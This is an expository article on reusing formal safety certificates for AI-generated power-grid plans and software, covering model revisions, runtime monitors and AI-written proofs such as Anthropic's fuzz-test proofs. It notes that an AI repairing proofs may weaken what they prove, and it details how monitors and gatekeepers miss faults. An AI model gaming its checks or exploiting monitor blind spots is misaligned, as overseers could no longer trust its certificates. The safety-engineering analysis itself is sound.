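When better data lets the engineers narrow the demand range from 3,000–5,000 MW to 3,200–4,800 MW, the old proofs still refer to the old model, so a checker will not accept them on their own. It also needs a proof that the new range lies inside the old one, and a single such proof works for all 1,000 plans.

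If the revised model allows more futures, the old theorems remain true of the old model but do not cover the new cases. Suppose electric cars raise the top of the demand range from 5,000 MW to 5,400 MW. Plan A puts 18% of demand on the 1,000 MW line, and plan B puts 19% on it. At the old peak they loaded the line with 900 and 950 MW, so both were safe. At the new peak plan A loads it with 972 MW and is still safe, but plan B overloads it with 1,026 MW. The operator cannot tell which plans are still safe until someone checks them.

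The operator can find out faster if the certificates include intermediate results. If plan A's certificate proves only that the line stays below 1,000 MW, the prover may have to start again. If it also proves that the line carries at most 18% of demand, the new case can be checked with a single multiplication.

| Revision | Old certificates | Machine work | Human judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand range narrows to 3,200–4,800 MW | All survive | One proof for all plans | Is the new range too narrow? |
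| Top of the demand range rises to 5,400 MW | None carries over automatically | Re-check all, re-prove the failures | Is the new range wide enough? |
| Line's limit rises to 1,050 MW | All survive | One proof for all plans | Can the line really carry that much? |
| Line's limit falls to 940 MW | None carries over automatically | Re-check all, re-prove the failures | Is the new limit low enough? |
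| Engineers add a new line | None carries over automatically | Re-check plans that affect nearby lines | Does the model describe the new flows correctly? |

Unlike widening the model, loosening the specification keeps every certificate valid because it only adds acceptable futures, while tightening it can invalidate some. With a limit of 940 MW and the original demand range, for example, plan A's certificate survives but plan B's, at 950 MW, does not. A new power line redirects current, which makes some futures possible and others impossible, so it neither narrows nor widens the model.

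*AI-Assisted Completion of CertiGC Proofs* (2026) provides a real example of a widened model. It concerns a garbage collector, a program that finds memory no longer in use and frees it. The original proof did not cover objects that a program can alter after creating them. Without such alterations, an object normally refers only to older objects, because younger ones did not exist when it was created. Altering an old object can make it refer to a younger one, and the collector has to keep track of these references. People added that record-keeping to the collector, and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, helped repair the parts of the model and proof that no longer fitted.

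The rule that narrower models preserve certificates holds for claims that nothing bad will happen, but it can fail for claims that something remains possible. Suppose a standing plan's certificate proves that the operator will always have some way to restore supply, and one such way is to import power from a neighbour. If the neighbour cancels the contract, the model allows fewer futures and the certificate is void.

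If the model gives a generator a 2% chance of failing and engineers correct it to 1%, neither model contains the other, so the old proofs do not carry over automatically. If the old model had allowed any chance between 0.5% and 2%, the new figure would lie inside that range and the certificates would remain valid. A model with wide ranges therefore needs less re-proving after later corrections, but fewer safe plans can be certified against it.

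Some specifications, like the kind in Dalrymple's plan, compare the AI's action with doing nothing. If engineers had wrongly expected a line to fail whatever the AI did, that failure would not count against the AI. Correcting the mistake makes the do-nothing future safer, so an AI plan that once passed may now fail.

### A valid certificate for a wrong model

None of this shows that a revision is right. Suppose the engineers were wrong to narrow the demand range, and demand still reaches 4,950 MW on a cold evening. The old plans are still safe, because their proofs covered demand up to 5,000 MW, but new plans may not be. Plan C puts 20.5% of demand on the 1,000 MW line, which is 984 MW at the supposed peak of 4,800 MW, so the gatekeeper accepts it. On the cold evening the line carries about 1,015 MW. Plans like C are often cheap because they use the line close to its limit, so a strong planner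 will tend to find them.

Re-running all 1,000 old certificates would not have revealed the mistake. In the extreme case, an engineer enters contradictory limits and the model allows no futures. Every plan then passes, because the model contains no future in which it could fail. A simple precaution is to replay recorded days and check that the revised model still allows each one. This would catch the contradiction, and also the narrow range if the records include a cold enough evening.

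Machine work is therefore needed most after the model is widened or the specification tightened, because proofs then fail, which also shows the operator that something has changed. Narrowing the model or loosening the specification lets new unsafe plans through without making any proof fail, so these revisions most need human judgement. An operator who allocated audit effort by counting broken proofs would focus on the wrong revisions.

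Researchers who work on proofs about software describe the same risk. The CertiGC report says the main danger is now that definitions or theorem statements have stopped expressing the intended result, since the checker would reject a bad proof. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds distinguishes the specification, the program that implements it and the reality people care about, and he considers the gap at each step a substantial difficulty.

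Tegmark and Omohundro propose to regulate revisions with "provable meta-contracts", machine-enforced rules for changing other rules. A meta-contract might require a vote before anyone alters a limit. For the grid, it could require two independent engineers to approve any narrowing of the model. This would add human review where the checker gives no warning, but it would not ensure that the engineers were right.

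### Proving the parts separately

A revision would do less damage if each proof depended on only part of the model. Assume-guarantee reasoning is a way to arrange this. The prover divides the system into components and proves for each one that it will keep a promise to its surroundings, its guarantee, so long as its surroundings keep certain promises to it, its assumptions. With ⟨*A*⟩ *C* ⟨*G*⟩ meaning that component *C* guarantees *G* whenever *A* holds, the basic rule is

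$$\frac{\langle A\rangle\; C_1\;\langle G\rangle \qquad\quad \langle \text{true}\rangle\; C_2\;\langle A\rangle}{\langle \text{true}\rangle\; C_1 \text{ and } C_2 \text{ together}\;\langle G\rangle}$$

Suppose a cable joins the northern half of the grid to the southern half. The northern proof shows that no northern line is overloaded, assuming the south never draws more than 400 MW through the cable, and the southern proof shows that the south stays within that limit. Together they prove that the northern lines are safe, and neither proof needs to describe the other half in detail. If the engineers rebuild a southern substation, they have to prove the 400 MW limit again, but the northern proof still holds. If the south now needs 450 MW, they have to revise the northern proof as well.

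Real systems usually have assumptions in both directions. The north may rely on the south to limit its demand while the south relies on the north to keep the voltage steady. The two proofs can't simply assume each other's conclusions, because both guarantees might fail at the same moment. The usual solution is to prove, step by step through time, that if both sides have met their guarantees so far, each will meet its own at the next step.

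*Function Contracts and Beyond* (2026) applies the idea to libraries of C code. AI agents prove that each function meets its contract, relying on the contracts of the functions it calls, not their code. Once the shared contracts are stable, many agents can work in parallel. Attempting a proof can reveal a condition missing from the original specification. The agents then revise the specification and the proof together, checking each change against the uses that people have approved.

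Some parts of an AI system have no natural contract. For example, nobody can write down exactly what it means for a neural network to recognise a pedestrian. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge this and point to techniques that automatically infer the division into parts and the contracts between them. A contract for the grid's demand forecaster might require its forecasts to be within 5% of true demand. No proof can show that people will use electricity as predicted, so the evidence that the forecaster meets this contract would have to come from past records and continued monitoring.

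### What has to be done again

If a system records which definitions and contracts each proof uses, it can work out what a revision affects. After an edit, it marks everything that depends on the edited item, directly or through other proofs, and reruns the checker only on the marked proofs. Only those that fail go to an AI prover. Human auditors review the edited definition and any contract that had to change because of it.

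Re-checking covers everything downstream of the edit but takes little time. At a tenth of a second each, the 1,000 standing plans would take under two minutes. Only the certificates that fail need re-proving, which can be laborious even with AI help. Re-auditing covers only what people changed, which is often small. The CertiGC report notes that theorem statements and the definitions behind them are far shorter than the proofs, so a reviewer has much less to read.

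The 2026 version of *Safeguarded AI* plans a database of models and proofs that does not need to be completely re-checked each time a fact is added. A new fact cannot invalidate an old proof, but an edit can, so after an edit the system must trace which proofs depend on the changed part. *Function Contracts and Beyond* describes a coordinating agent that pauses the affected proof tasks while the system rebuilds whatever they depend on, and then re-checks the dependents.

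An AI that repairs broken proofs also needs limits on what it can change, since the easiest way to make a failed proof pass may be to weaken what it proves. *Contract-Aware Rescue of a Drifted Isabelle Development* (2026) describes repairing a set of proofs about a two-tank system. OpenAI models proposed the repairs, the proof assistant Isabelle checked each proof, and the researchers checked changes to the files against separate contracts. For the grid, such a contract could forbid the repairing AI to change the model or the specification, so that re-proving never creates a need for re-auditing without someone knowing.

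If the engineers divided the grid model into 40 regions, each with its own contract, a revision that stayed inside one region would require repeating about a fortieth of the audit, instead of the quarter assumed earlier. The cost of revisions would then fall from £19.03 a plan to £1.90. This is the best case, because it assumes that the audit divides as neatly as the proofs do.

This doesn't hold for assumptions that every region shares. All parts of a connected grid run at the same frequency, and each region's proofs might assume that it stays between 49.8 and 50.2 hertz. If the operator closes several power stations whose heavy turbines helped to steady the frequency, the engineers may have to widen that range. The edit changes one line of the model, but every proof in all 40 regions depends on that line. The checker has to run on all the proofs again, and many may fail and need to be replaced.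 The auditors in each region must also judge whether their models of generators and transformers still hold at the lower frequencies.

The system tracks that dependence, but it does not show that the engineers of all 40 regions copied their cable ratings from the same old spreadsheet, because that link is not part of any proof. If the spreadsheet is wrong, dependency tracking will show 40 separate facts, each with its own small set of dependents. *Function Contracts and Beyond* includes an audit of the axioms and outside premises that the proofs use. An operator who did the same could also record where each premise came from, so that the common source would appear in the list.

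### Policies that everyone trusts once

The idea of checking proofs from anyone against a single trusted set of rules dates from the 1990s. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) describes a way for an operating system's kernel, its most privileged part, to accept programs from untrusted sources. The kernel publishes a safety policy, and each program comes with a formal proof that it obeys the policy. *Proof-Carrying Code* (Necula, 1997) describes the mechanism for host computers in general. The host can check the proof quickly, without using cryptography or consulting anyone else, so it doesn't have to trust the program's author.

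People now apply the same division of labour to AI. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) lets any AI model supply a proof and relies on the checker to reject wrong ones. It sends simple steps to the automation already in the proof assistant Lean, and harder ones to an AI prover.

Tegmark and Omohundro add that an operating system could store a record of the proofs it has checked, so that each program needs checking only the first time it runs. This would help with the 1,000 standing plans, which the operator might use many times. It would do little for the five-minute plans, which are all different, although the system could store results that many of them share, such as the one about the new demand range. The system must also record which version of the model and specification each check used. Otherwise, after the engineers lowered a line's limit to 940 MW, the gatekeeper would keep accepting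 plan B because it had passed before.

A mistake in the policy is a more serious weakness. The early policies were fairly narrow. *A Type-Preserving Compiler Infrastructure* (League, 2002) lists the harms to prevent, such as a downloaded program crashing the device or interfering with other programs' data, and concentrates on safety because full correctness is hard. Even a narrow policy needs detailed rules about what each instruction may do. If one rule wrongly let a program treat any number as a valid memory address, a hostile author could write a proof for a harmful program. The checker would accept it every time, because the proof would follow the rules as written. Correcting the rule would void every proof that had used it, including those of harmless programs.

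Later researchers reduced this risk by proving the rules from a definition of the processor's instructions, which left fewer rules for people to take on trust. Engineers could similarly prove the parts of the grid model that follow from the laws of electrical circuits. People would still have to judge the limits on demand, which do not follow from any such laws.

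## Experiments on noticing that the world has left the model

Limits on demand that engineers judge correctly in January can be wrong by December. The (1−ε)ⁿ bound from Dalrymple and colleagues leaves little room for such errors. Over a year of grid plans, an ε of 10⁻⁵ guarantees only about a 35% chance of staying safe, while an ε of 10⁻⁷ guarantees about 99%.

No operator could confirm an ε of 10⁻⁷ by watching the system, because 95% confidence would require about 30 million consecutive plans without a model error, or 285 years of plans. The bound also holds only if ε stays below the same ceiling all year. If ε starts at 10⁻⁷ and doubles every month as the grid changes, the guaranteed chance of a safe year falls from 99% to about 3%. If engineers update the model every quarter, returning ε to 10⁻⁷ each time, the guaranteed chance is about 98%.

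Dalrymple and colleagues advise developers to assume such drift. They give the example of a self-driving car that has covered a million miles safely. That record may stop being good evidence of safety once human drivers get used to such cars and drive more aggressively around them. Reuse makes this worse, because battery owners and other traders have more reason to study the planner and adapt to it when more plans depend on one audit.

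They therefore want the relevant parts of a world model to be open to auditing or monitoring while the system runs. In their self-driving example, monitors check assumptions about the car's operating conditions. If those assumptions are about to fail, the car switches to a backup system that has a shorter specification and a model that assumes less.

### From a proof to a monitor

Deciding what to check is the hard part of building a runtime monitor. In *ModelPlex*, Mitsch and Platzer (2016) derive the check from the safety proof. Their running example is a water tank that holds *m* litres and must not overflow. At least once every *τ* seconds, a controller measures the volume *x* and sets a flow *f*, where a negative flow drains the tank. In the model, the controller may choose any flow from −1 litre per second up to (*m* − *x*)/*τ*, and the volume then changes at exactly the rate *f*. The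 proof shows that the volume always stays between 0 and *m*.

That proof covers every run of the model. If some run could have produced what the sensors show, the proof applies to what happened, so the monitor only has to test whether such a run exists. A theorem prover called KeYmaera X turns that question into arithmetic before the system starts. It replaces the controller's choice with a limit on *f*, and the differential equation for the water with its solution. With *t* for the time since the last measurement and *x*⁺ for the new one, the result for the tank amounts to

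$$-1\le f\le\frac{m-x}{\tau},\qquad 0\le t\le\tau,\qquad x^{+}=x+f\,t,\qquad x^{+}\ge 0$$

Suppose a 10-litre tank holds 9.5 litres and is measured every second. The first condition allows an inflow of at most 0.5 litres per second. If the controller requests 0.8, the monitor blocks the command before the valve moves. If the controller requests 0.3, the command passes, and the tank should hold 9.8 litres a second later. A reading of 9.9 would then set off the alarm, even though the tank hasn't overflowed, because no run of the model ends at 9.9 litres. Water might be leaking in from another pipe.

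The theorem prover does the difficult work of deriving a monitor only once per model version, and each later check takes a few multiplications and comparisons. That work is therefore spread over many outputs, as the work of the audit is.

After an alarm, a simpler fallback controller must take over early, because a physical system cannot go back and try again. *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) gives the example of a car that must stay at least one foot from other cars. A monitor that checked only the one-foot gap would often react when a collision was already unavoidable, so the derived monitor checks the stopping distance at the car's current speed.

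The 2018 paper proves two results about recovery. When the controller makes a bad decision, the fallback can replace it before it has any physical effect, and the system stays safe. When the world departs from the model, the effect has already begun by the time a sensor detects it, so the second theorem shows only that the system would have stayed safe, according to the model, if the fallback had acted at the start of the departure. ModelPlex therefore guarantees a safe fallback only if the real system departs from the model by a limited amount. For example, opening the drain saves the tank if the leak is slower than the drain. People have to judge that limit, so a monitor adds an item to the audit, though it is much smaller than the model.

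A model can also be wrong without being dangerous. Platzer (2019), in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, verifies a model of a ball that loses no speed when it bounces, and proves that it never rises above its starting height. The monitor derived from this model requires the ball to leave the ground as fast as it hit it. A real ball fails this test at its first bounce, even though it bounces lower than the model predicts and so still satisfies the safety condition. A real bounce would pass if the model allowed any loss of speed, from none to all. Wide ranges in the grid model prevent false alarms in the same way, but they also make the gatekeeper refuse more safe plans and let the world change further before the monitor raises an alarm.

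### Learning agents with a wrong model

The tank and the ball are teaching examples. A better test for AI checks whether a monitor still helps when a learning system chooses the actions and the verified model is wrong. Fulton and Platzer tested this in 2018 using simulated cruise control, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*. One car follows another and can brake, accelerate or hold its relative speed. It learns by trial and error using Q-learning, a simple method that keeps a running estimate of how good each action is in each situation.

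An ordinary learner could do anything. A second learner could choose only actions that the proof allowed, for as long as the monitor found no mismatch between the simulator and the model. After training, the researchers ran each learner from 12,848 starting positions, leaving out those from which even full braking would end in a crash. These are the results after 100,000 training steps:

| Simulator | Learner | Crashed | Lost the lead car | Followed steadily |
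|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the model | Restricted | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
| Matches the model | Ordinary | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |
| Departs from the model at random | Restricted | 5 | 12,359 | 484 |
| Departs from the model at random | Ordinary | 10,561 | 2,242 | 45 |

The restricted learner never crashed while the model was accurate, as the theory predicts, but it lost the car in front from 96% of the starting positions. (The paper's text describes fewer such cases than for the ordinary learner, but its tables show the reverse.) The ordinary learner crashed from 82% of the starting positions, so it was a weak baseline, and the comparison shows little about how much restrictions would hurt a capable planner's performance.

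For the lower half of the table, the simulator cut the gap between the cars by two units with 5% probability, which the model did not allow for. The restricted learner then crashed from three to seven starting positions, depending on how long it had trained. At a perturbation setting of 50%, it crashed from 41. A version rewarded for returning to conditions the model described crashed from 34.

So a somewhat wrong model was still very useful. But these errors were random jolts, after which the simulator followed the model again. Drift is different, because a grid whose evening demand has grown does not return to last year's pattern at the next step. Grid operators also would not copy the experiment's response to an alarm. Once the monitor found a mismatch, the learner could take any action, on the reasoning that the proof no longer justified the restriction.

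A year later, Fulton and Platzer (2019), in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the single model with a list of candidates. The learner may take an action only if it is safe under every remaining candidate. After each step, the program deletes any candidate inconsistent with what happened, so the restrictions loosen as evidence comes in. A second version prioritizes safe actions whose outcomes will distinguish the candidates.

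In the new cruise-control test, the car's acceleration differed from the command by an unknown factor that changed between episodes but not within them. Over 1,000 episodes of up to 100 steps, the learner with several models had 204 fewer crashes than the 2018 method and broke no safety rule. In another test, a car had to cross an intersection and then avoid a pedestrian, and the program restored the full list of candidates at the start of each new task.

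The safety proof assumes that the true model is on the list of candidates. If it is not, the program may delete every candidate, and then the rule "safe according to every remaining candidate" permits everything because no candidates remain. A gatekeeper built this way would have to raise an alarm when the list is empty.

The method also works better with exact equations than with wide ranges. Suppose a grid operator keeps two candidate models, one allowing demand up to 5,000 MW and the other up to 5,400 MW. A reading of 5,100 MW eliminates the first. No reading can eliminate the second and leave the first, because any demand up to 5,000 MW fits both. The gatekeeper would therefore have to plan for 5,400 MW until a person decided that level was no longer plausible and relaxed the rule.

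Fulton and Platzer generate the candidate models with software that edits a model and its proof together, for example by adding a noise term and adjusting the controller to match. This avoids redoing the proof after a change, which is a large part of the work when certificates have to remain valid after revisions. A person must still judge whether the list of candidates is wide enough.

### What a monitor misses

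All these monitors compare measurements with predictions, so they can miss a change that stays within the measurement error. Suppose the grid model treats a line's resistance as constant, and an instrument measures it to within 0.1 ohm, so two readings of the same resistance can differ by up to 0.2 ohms. A monitor that compares each reading only with the previous one will accept a rise of 0.05 ohms at every step indefinitely. Mitsch and Platzer's 2018 analysis puts a limit on the total drift such a monitor can miss, but after a day of five-minute readings that limit is 57.8 ohms.

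Their remedy is to keep track of the range of true values consistent with every reading so far. If the readings are 0.50, 0.55, 0.60, 0.65 and 0.70 ohms, only a true value of exactly 0.60 is consistent with all five. A sixth reading of 0.75 leaves no possible value, which sets off the alarm. This assumes that the instrument stays within its stated accuracy. A drifting instrument also sets off the alarm, so an engineer has to find out whether the instrument or the true value has changed.

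Other faults never appear in the measurements. A wrong cable rating doesn't affect how current flows, so the readings match the model's predictions and the monitor raises no alarm until the cable fails. Detecting the error earlier would require a temperature sensor on the cable, and somebody would first have to suspect the rating.

Some harm also appears long after the decision. A cable that runs slightly too hot may lose years of insulation life without any fault that day. If the damage takes two years to show, the gatekeeper will have accepted another 210,240 plans by then. The delay would matter even more for the model of the human body that supporters of guaranteed safe AI hope for, since a chemical can injure the liver slowly. Checking the state after each output would be of little use there, so the evidence would have to come from medical records.

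These experiments used hand-written equations with a few variables. Many newer systems learn their world models from data. Recent methods can also learn a monitor from simulator runs, but its alarms are then only as good as the simulator. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys 163 works on the safety of learned world models and concludes that predictive accuracy alone does not establish safety. One reason is that planners favor actions whose results the model predicts too optimistically. Another is that a model trained for a task may discard details that matter only for safety.

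Wang and colleagues also treat updating as a stage where errors can persist. Updating complicates monitoring because a model retrained on recent data changes along with the world. A monitor that compares the current model with the world therefore finds little disagreement, even when both have moved far from what the auditors approved. The monitor should compare the world with the audited version of the model.

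*Security of World-Model-Based Embodied AI* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses the phrase "predictive safety illusion" for cases where the learned world model is itself the safety checker, and a confident but wrong prediction makes an unsafe action look certified. The paper is mostly about attackers, but an accidental error has the same effect. A monitor that shares sensors or training data with the planner will often be wrong at the same time as the planner. Two cheap monitors with separate sensors may therefore be more useful than one expensive monitor that shares everything with the model.

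### What alarms cost

Few papers report measured error rates for these monitors. Mitsch and Platzer (2018) report some from simulations with random disturbances and sensor noise, averaged over 100 runs of 50 control cycles each. With perfect sensors, the monitors classified every step correctly. With noisy sensors, the water-tank monitor raised a false alarm on about 7% of harmless steps, and about 6% of its all-clears were wrong. The monitor for a train-control model raised a false alarm on about 2% of harmless steps, and none of its all-clears were wrong.

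The 6% figure doesn't transfer to a grid, because it depends on how often the researchers injected faults. Where real faults are rare, nearly every all-clear will be right, even if the monitor misses the same share of faults. The false-alarm rates transfer more directly, since they come from ordinary operation. At the train model's 2% rate, a year of grid plans would produce about 2,100 false alarms. If each costs £500 for a more cautious plan and £200 for an engineer to investigate, the total is about £1.5 million a year, or £14 a plan. At the water tank's 7% rate, false alarms would cost £49 a plan, nearly twice the £26.28 that everything else costs.

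A monitor that immediately caught nine in ten faults would save £967,000 a year, which is less than either bill. With one fault a decade and re-audits at £500,000 each, the re-audits triggered by true alarms would cost about £45,000 a year. The remaining £922,000 would pay for about 1,300 false alarms a year, or false alarms on 1.25% of plans, before the cost of the monitor itself.

Requiring two alarms in a row would reduce false alarms. If false alarms were independent, the rate would fall from 2% to 0.04%, or about 42 a year. The real reduction would be smaller, because consecutive checks share a reading and one bad reading can trigger both. The second check also adds a five-minute delay, which is acceptable when an evening peak is growing slowly but may be too long when a transformer is failing.

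Engineers also have to sort alarms before any audit starts. If one false alarm in 1,000 led to a full re-audit, the operator would pay for about two unnecessary re-audits a year, costing £1 million in total. Alarms that identify a location are much cheaper to follow up. If the measured flows disagree with the model in only one of 40 regions, and the regions have separate contracts, the engineers may need to re-audit only that region, for about £12,500 instead of £500,000. Triggered re-audits can therefore be smaller than scheduled ones as well as better timed. They replace only the scheduled checks for measurable faults, so somebody still has to check the cable ratings on a fixed date.

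A monitor also limits where the operator may reuse the audit. If the gatekeeper switches to the cautious controller whenever demand goes above 5,000 MW, the auditors do not have to judge how the model behaves beyond that point, and certificates do not apply there. Suppose demand exceeds the limit for 200 hours a year, which is 2,400 plans. Spreading the audit and its revisions over the remaining plans raises their cost only from £23.78 to £24.34 each. The cautious plans add a larger cost of £1.2 million a year, and probably more, because good planning saves the most in peak hours. If the engineers could extend the audit to 5,400 MW for £500,000, a quarter of its original price, the extension would pay for itself in five months. If demand exceeded the limit for only ten hours a year, that would take more than eight years, and the operator would do better to leave the audit as it is.

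## One machine model behind many AI-written proofs

Fulton and Platzer's cruise-control models had only a few equations, and each served one small system. Software offers a much larger test of reuse, because there the "world" is a processor and an operating system, and thousands of programs run on the same ones. In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic and Theorem, a formal-methods firm, announced that Anthropic's model Claude had proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries. In Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), the researchers argue that such proofs no longer need the years of expert effort that made them impractical for most projects. (People spent about 20 person-years on seL4, a single small operating-system kernel.)

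The proofs cover 239 test programs for those libraries, and all rely on the same formal description of a RISC-V processor running Linux. RISC-V is an open standard that defines the instructions a processor can execute. The grid operator wants this arrangement, with one audited model behind many certificates, and these proofs are the largest trial of it so far. The main difference is that Claude was mostly proving properties of programs people had written.

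### From test programs to specifications

Writing a separate specification for each of 123 libraries would have taken a great deal of human work. The team avoided most of it by using existing tests. All the libraries are in OSS-Fuzz, Google's project for fuzzing open-source software. Fuzzing means running a program on huge numbers of random or altered inputs and watching for crashes. Each fuzz test is a small program that passes a string of bytes to some of the library's functions. It usually checks only that nothing crashes, not that the answer is right.

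According to OpenNET's Russian-language article *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), software then converted each fuzz test into a formal statement, and Claude proved that no input within a 64-megabyte (MB) limit makes the compiled program crash. A memory error or a failed assertion (a check that a programmer has written into the code) also counts as a failure, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The number of possible inputs within that limit has more than 150 million digits, while a fuzzer running overnight might try a hundred million inputs.

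In the notation for grid certificates, *M* is the model of the processor and Linux, *S* is "no crash", and *E* is the set of inputs under 64 MB. All three are the same for every test program, and no certificate depends on a sensor reading.

The proofs are written for Rocq, a proof assistant similar to Lean, and total about 180 million lines, or roughly 750,000 per test program. OpenNET gives a figure of 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction. Rocq checks the proofs, so nobody needs to read them.

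Claude also found hundreds of bugs that years of fuzzing had missed, and wrote fixes. One bug, in the XML parser libexpat, was a buffer overflow, in which a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for some data. The fixes are the closest thing in the study to AI outputs passing through a gatekeeper. But the shared specification is weak, because a fix that broke a library's normal function could still earn a certificate. For example, a library that rejects every input never crashes. Similarly, if a specification for the grid only forbade overloaded lines, switching off the whole region would satisfy it.

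Claude proved something stronger about one program: that the Linux kernel's version of the compression library zlib follows RFC 1950, the published standard for the zlib data format. That proof needed a specification of the format, which someone has to check against the standard and which can't be used to check libexpat. A specification that applies to every program is likely to cover little of what any one program should do.

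### What the certificates share

| Premise | Applies to | If it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The model describes RISC-V instructions correctly | All 239 | Any certificate that relies on the misdescribed instruction may be false |
| The model describes Linux's responses correctly | All 239 | The same, for programs that use the misdescribed response |
| The program has one thread and loads no outside code while running | All 239 | The certificate doesn't apply |
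| The hardware works as designed | All 239 | The certificate gives no assurance on that machine |
| The input is under 64 MB | All 239 | The certificate doesn't apply to that input |
| The fuzz test calls the functions that matter | One program | Other functions in the library have no guarantee |
| The user runs exactly these compiled bytes | One program | Somebody has to prove the new version |

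The first five rows are the shared audit. It also has to include the software that converts fuzz tests into formal statements, since a mistake there could weaken every theorem without making any proof fail. The last two rows need checking for each library, and the sixth takes judgement. Maintainers wrote these tests to find bugs, probably without thinking of them as specifications. If a test calls two functions out of forty, the certificate covers only what those two do.

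*AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind project that verified the reference code of the Signal messaging protocol as compiled for Arm processors. One AI agent writes specifications with human guidance, other agents search for proofs on their own, and Lean accepts a proof only if it matches the approved specification. The 6.5 million lines of proof depend on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model, a ratio of 250 to 1. An auditor would still have to read those 26,000 lines, which would fill about 500 printed pages, and only the part about Arm could be reused for the next program.

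Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, agree with Ammann that cheaper proofs leave specifications and models as the bottleneck. They work for a company that sells verification, so they have an interest in this conclusion. They add that a formal model can be worth its cost before anyone proves anything, as a reference for fuzzing and regression tests. The grid operator can therefore also spread the cost of the audit over simulations and staff training.

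### Moving to another processor

Both projects proved properties of compiled code, the bytes that the processor runs. This makes the shared audit smaller, because nobody has to trust the compiler or write a formal account of the C language. But it also makes each certificate more fragile, because recompiling a library with a newer compiler changes the bytes, and the old proof doesn't cover the new ones.

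The bug fixes help everyone because they change the source code, but the certificates cover only the RISC-V versions, and most phones and servers don't use RISC-V. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, reports a proof about a complete Linux program for x86, the processor family in most PCs and servers. Leip notes that x86 is notably harder to model than RISC-V and much more widely used.

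If the Anthropic team moved to x86, it could reuse the fuzz tests, the "no crash" condition and probably much of the description of Linux. It would need a new processor model with its own audit, and Claude would have to find all 239 proofs again. Verified Garbage (2026), an experimental cryptography library written by AI, already follows this pattern. Its developers specify each algorithm in Lean, model six instruction sets, and have AI write and verify separate code for each combination.

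The human work therefore grows with the sum of processors and test programs, while the machine work grows with their product. With six processors and 239 test programs, people would have to audit six processor models and the same 239 tests. The AI would have to find 1,434 proofs, totalling more than a billion lines at the present average length. This is a good division of labour as long as computing time is cheaper than experts' time.

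Even two chips from one family can differ enough to matter. Symbolic Software (2026), a security firm, reports that libcrux, a partly verified cryptography library, produced different keys and signatures from the same starting value on an Arm server chip and an Apple chip, which is also Arm. Some chips have no built-in instruction for one step of the calculation, so the library used its own code for that step, which was unverified and wrong. Even a perfect model and perfect proofs for the built-in instruction would not have protected users whose chips ran the substitute code.

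### Faults in the foundations

Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, found a mistake in a RISC-V model that many researchers share. (Zeldovich also co-wrote the Anthropic post.) They verified xv6, a small Unix-like teaching operating system, with Claude writing the proofs. They started from the model that RISC-V International, the body behind the standard, has adopted as its formal specification. It is written in Sail, a language for describing processors.

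The Sail model breaks each instruction into smaller steps, so one core may be looking up an address in the kernel's memory map while another is changing that map. Kaashoek and Zeldovich added their own models of shared memory, disks, interrupts and power failures, and called the whole framework MachCSL. Under their main theorem, if a user types "echo hello world", the system can print only "hello world" or one of a few listed errors on the screen. The project took 102 days and 1.6 million lines of Rocq, or about 180 lines for each of the kernel's 8,725 instructions. That is over five times the ratio in OpenNET's example, as might be expected for a kernel that runs on eight cores at once.

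They also found 11 bugs in xv6, one in the Sail model, and one in the software that translates Sail into Lean. The translation bug did not affect their own results, which used Rocq, but it could affect anyone who had already built Lean proofs on the translated model. The developers of SP1 Hypercube had done so, though whether the bug affects any of their theorems depends on which instructions it concerned. The safe course would be to regenerate the translation and rerun the checker.

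SP1 Hypercube is a virtual machine from Succinct Labs. It runs RISC-V programs and produces a cryptographic proof that it ran them correctly, so others don't have to rerun them. In October 2025, Succinct and the security firm Nethermind announced Lean proofs for 62 of its instructions, with the Sail model as the specification. In *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*, Gunton (2026) went through the code and listed everything those proofs assume.

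The announcement had already named the standard assumptions, which are that Lean's core checker and the translation into Lean are correct, and that the developers rendered the official specification faithfully. It also named some non-standard assumptions, which are that memory is consistent, that certain lookup tables are right, and that the machine's separate components pass results to one another correctly. Each theorem therefore covers a single step, and it is still an assumption that the steps join up into a correct run.

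Gunton found more assumptions in the code. The whole set depends on four axioms, which Lean accepts without proof. Two state that optional features are off. The other two state that a memory-protection check always succeeds, which the developers asserted because a loop in the Sail model was too long for Lean to work through. Other premises apply to particular groups of instructions. For example, the premises for every instruction that reads or writes memory include seven particular machine settings.

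One premise, used in only one theorem, hid a bug. The JALR instruction adds an offset to a stored number and jumps to the resulting address. The standard says to set the last binary digit of the sum to zero before jumping. If the stored number is 1,000 and the offset is 5, the sum is 1,005 and the program should jump to 1,004. SP1 skipped that correction, so it rejected this legitimate step because 1,005 is not divisible by 4. The theorem did not expose the bug because it assumed that the uncorrected sum was divisible by 4, which excluded this case. According to a comment in the code, the premise could be proved in a newer version.

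The Sail model had the rule right, so auditing the shared model could not have found the error. The official RISC-V test suite, whose expected answers also come from the Sail model, did find it. SP1 passed 62 of 64 tests. One failure was this error, and the other was an instruction that SP1 has never implemented. The proofs and the tests thus relied on the same model, but the tests exposed an error that the proofs had excluded by assumption.

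Another fault lay underneath programs written in Lean. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes a weekend of fuzzing lean-zip, a version of zlib that ten AI agents wrote and verified. The central theorem is that decompressing compressed data returns the original, for any data under one gigabyte. The blogger removed the proofs and documentation so that Claude would not know the code was verified, then told it to look for flaws. Claude ran 105 million tests in about 19 hours and found no memory errors in the verified code. It did crash the part that opens ZIP archives, but nobody had proved anything about that part.

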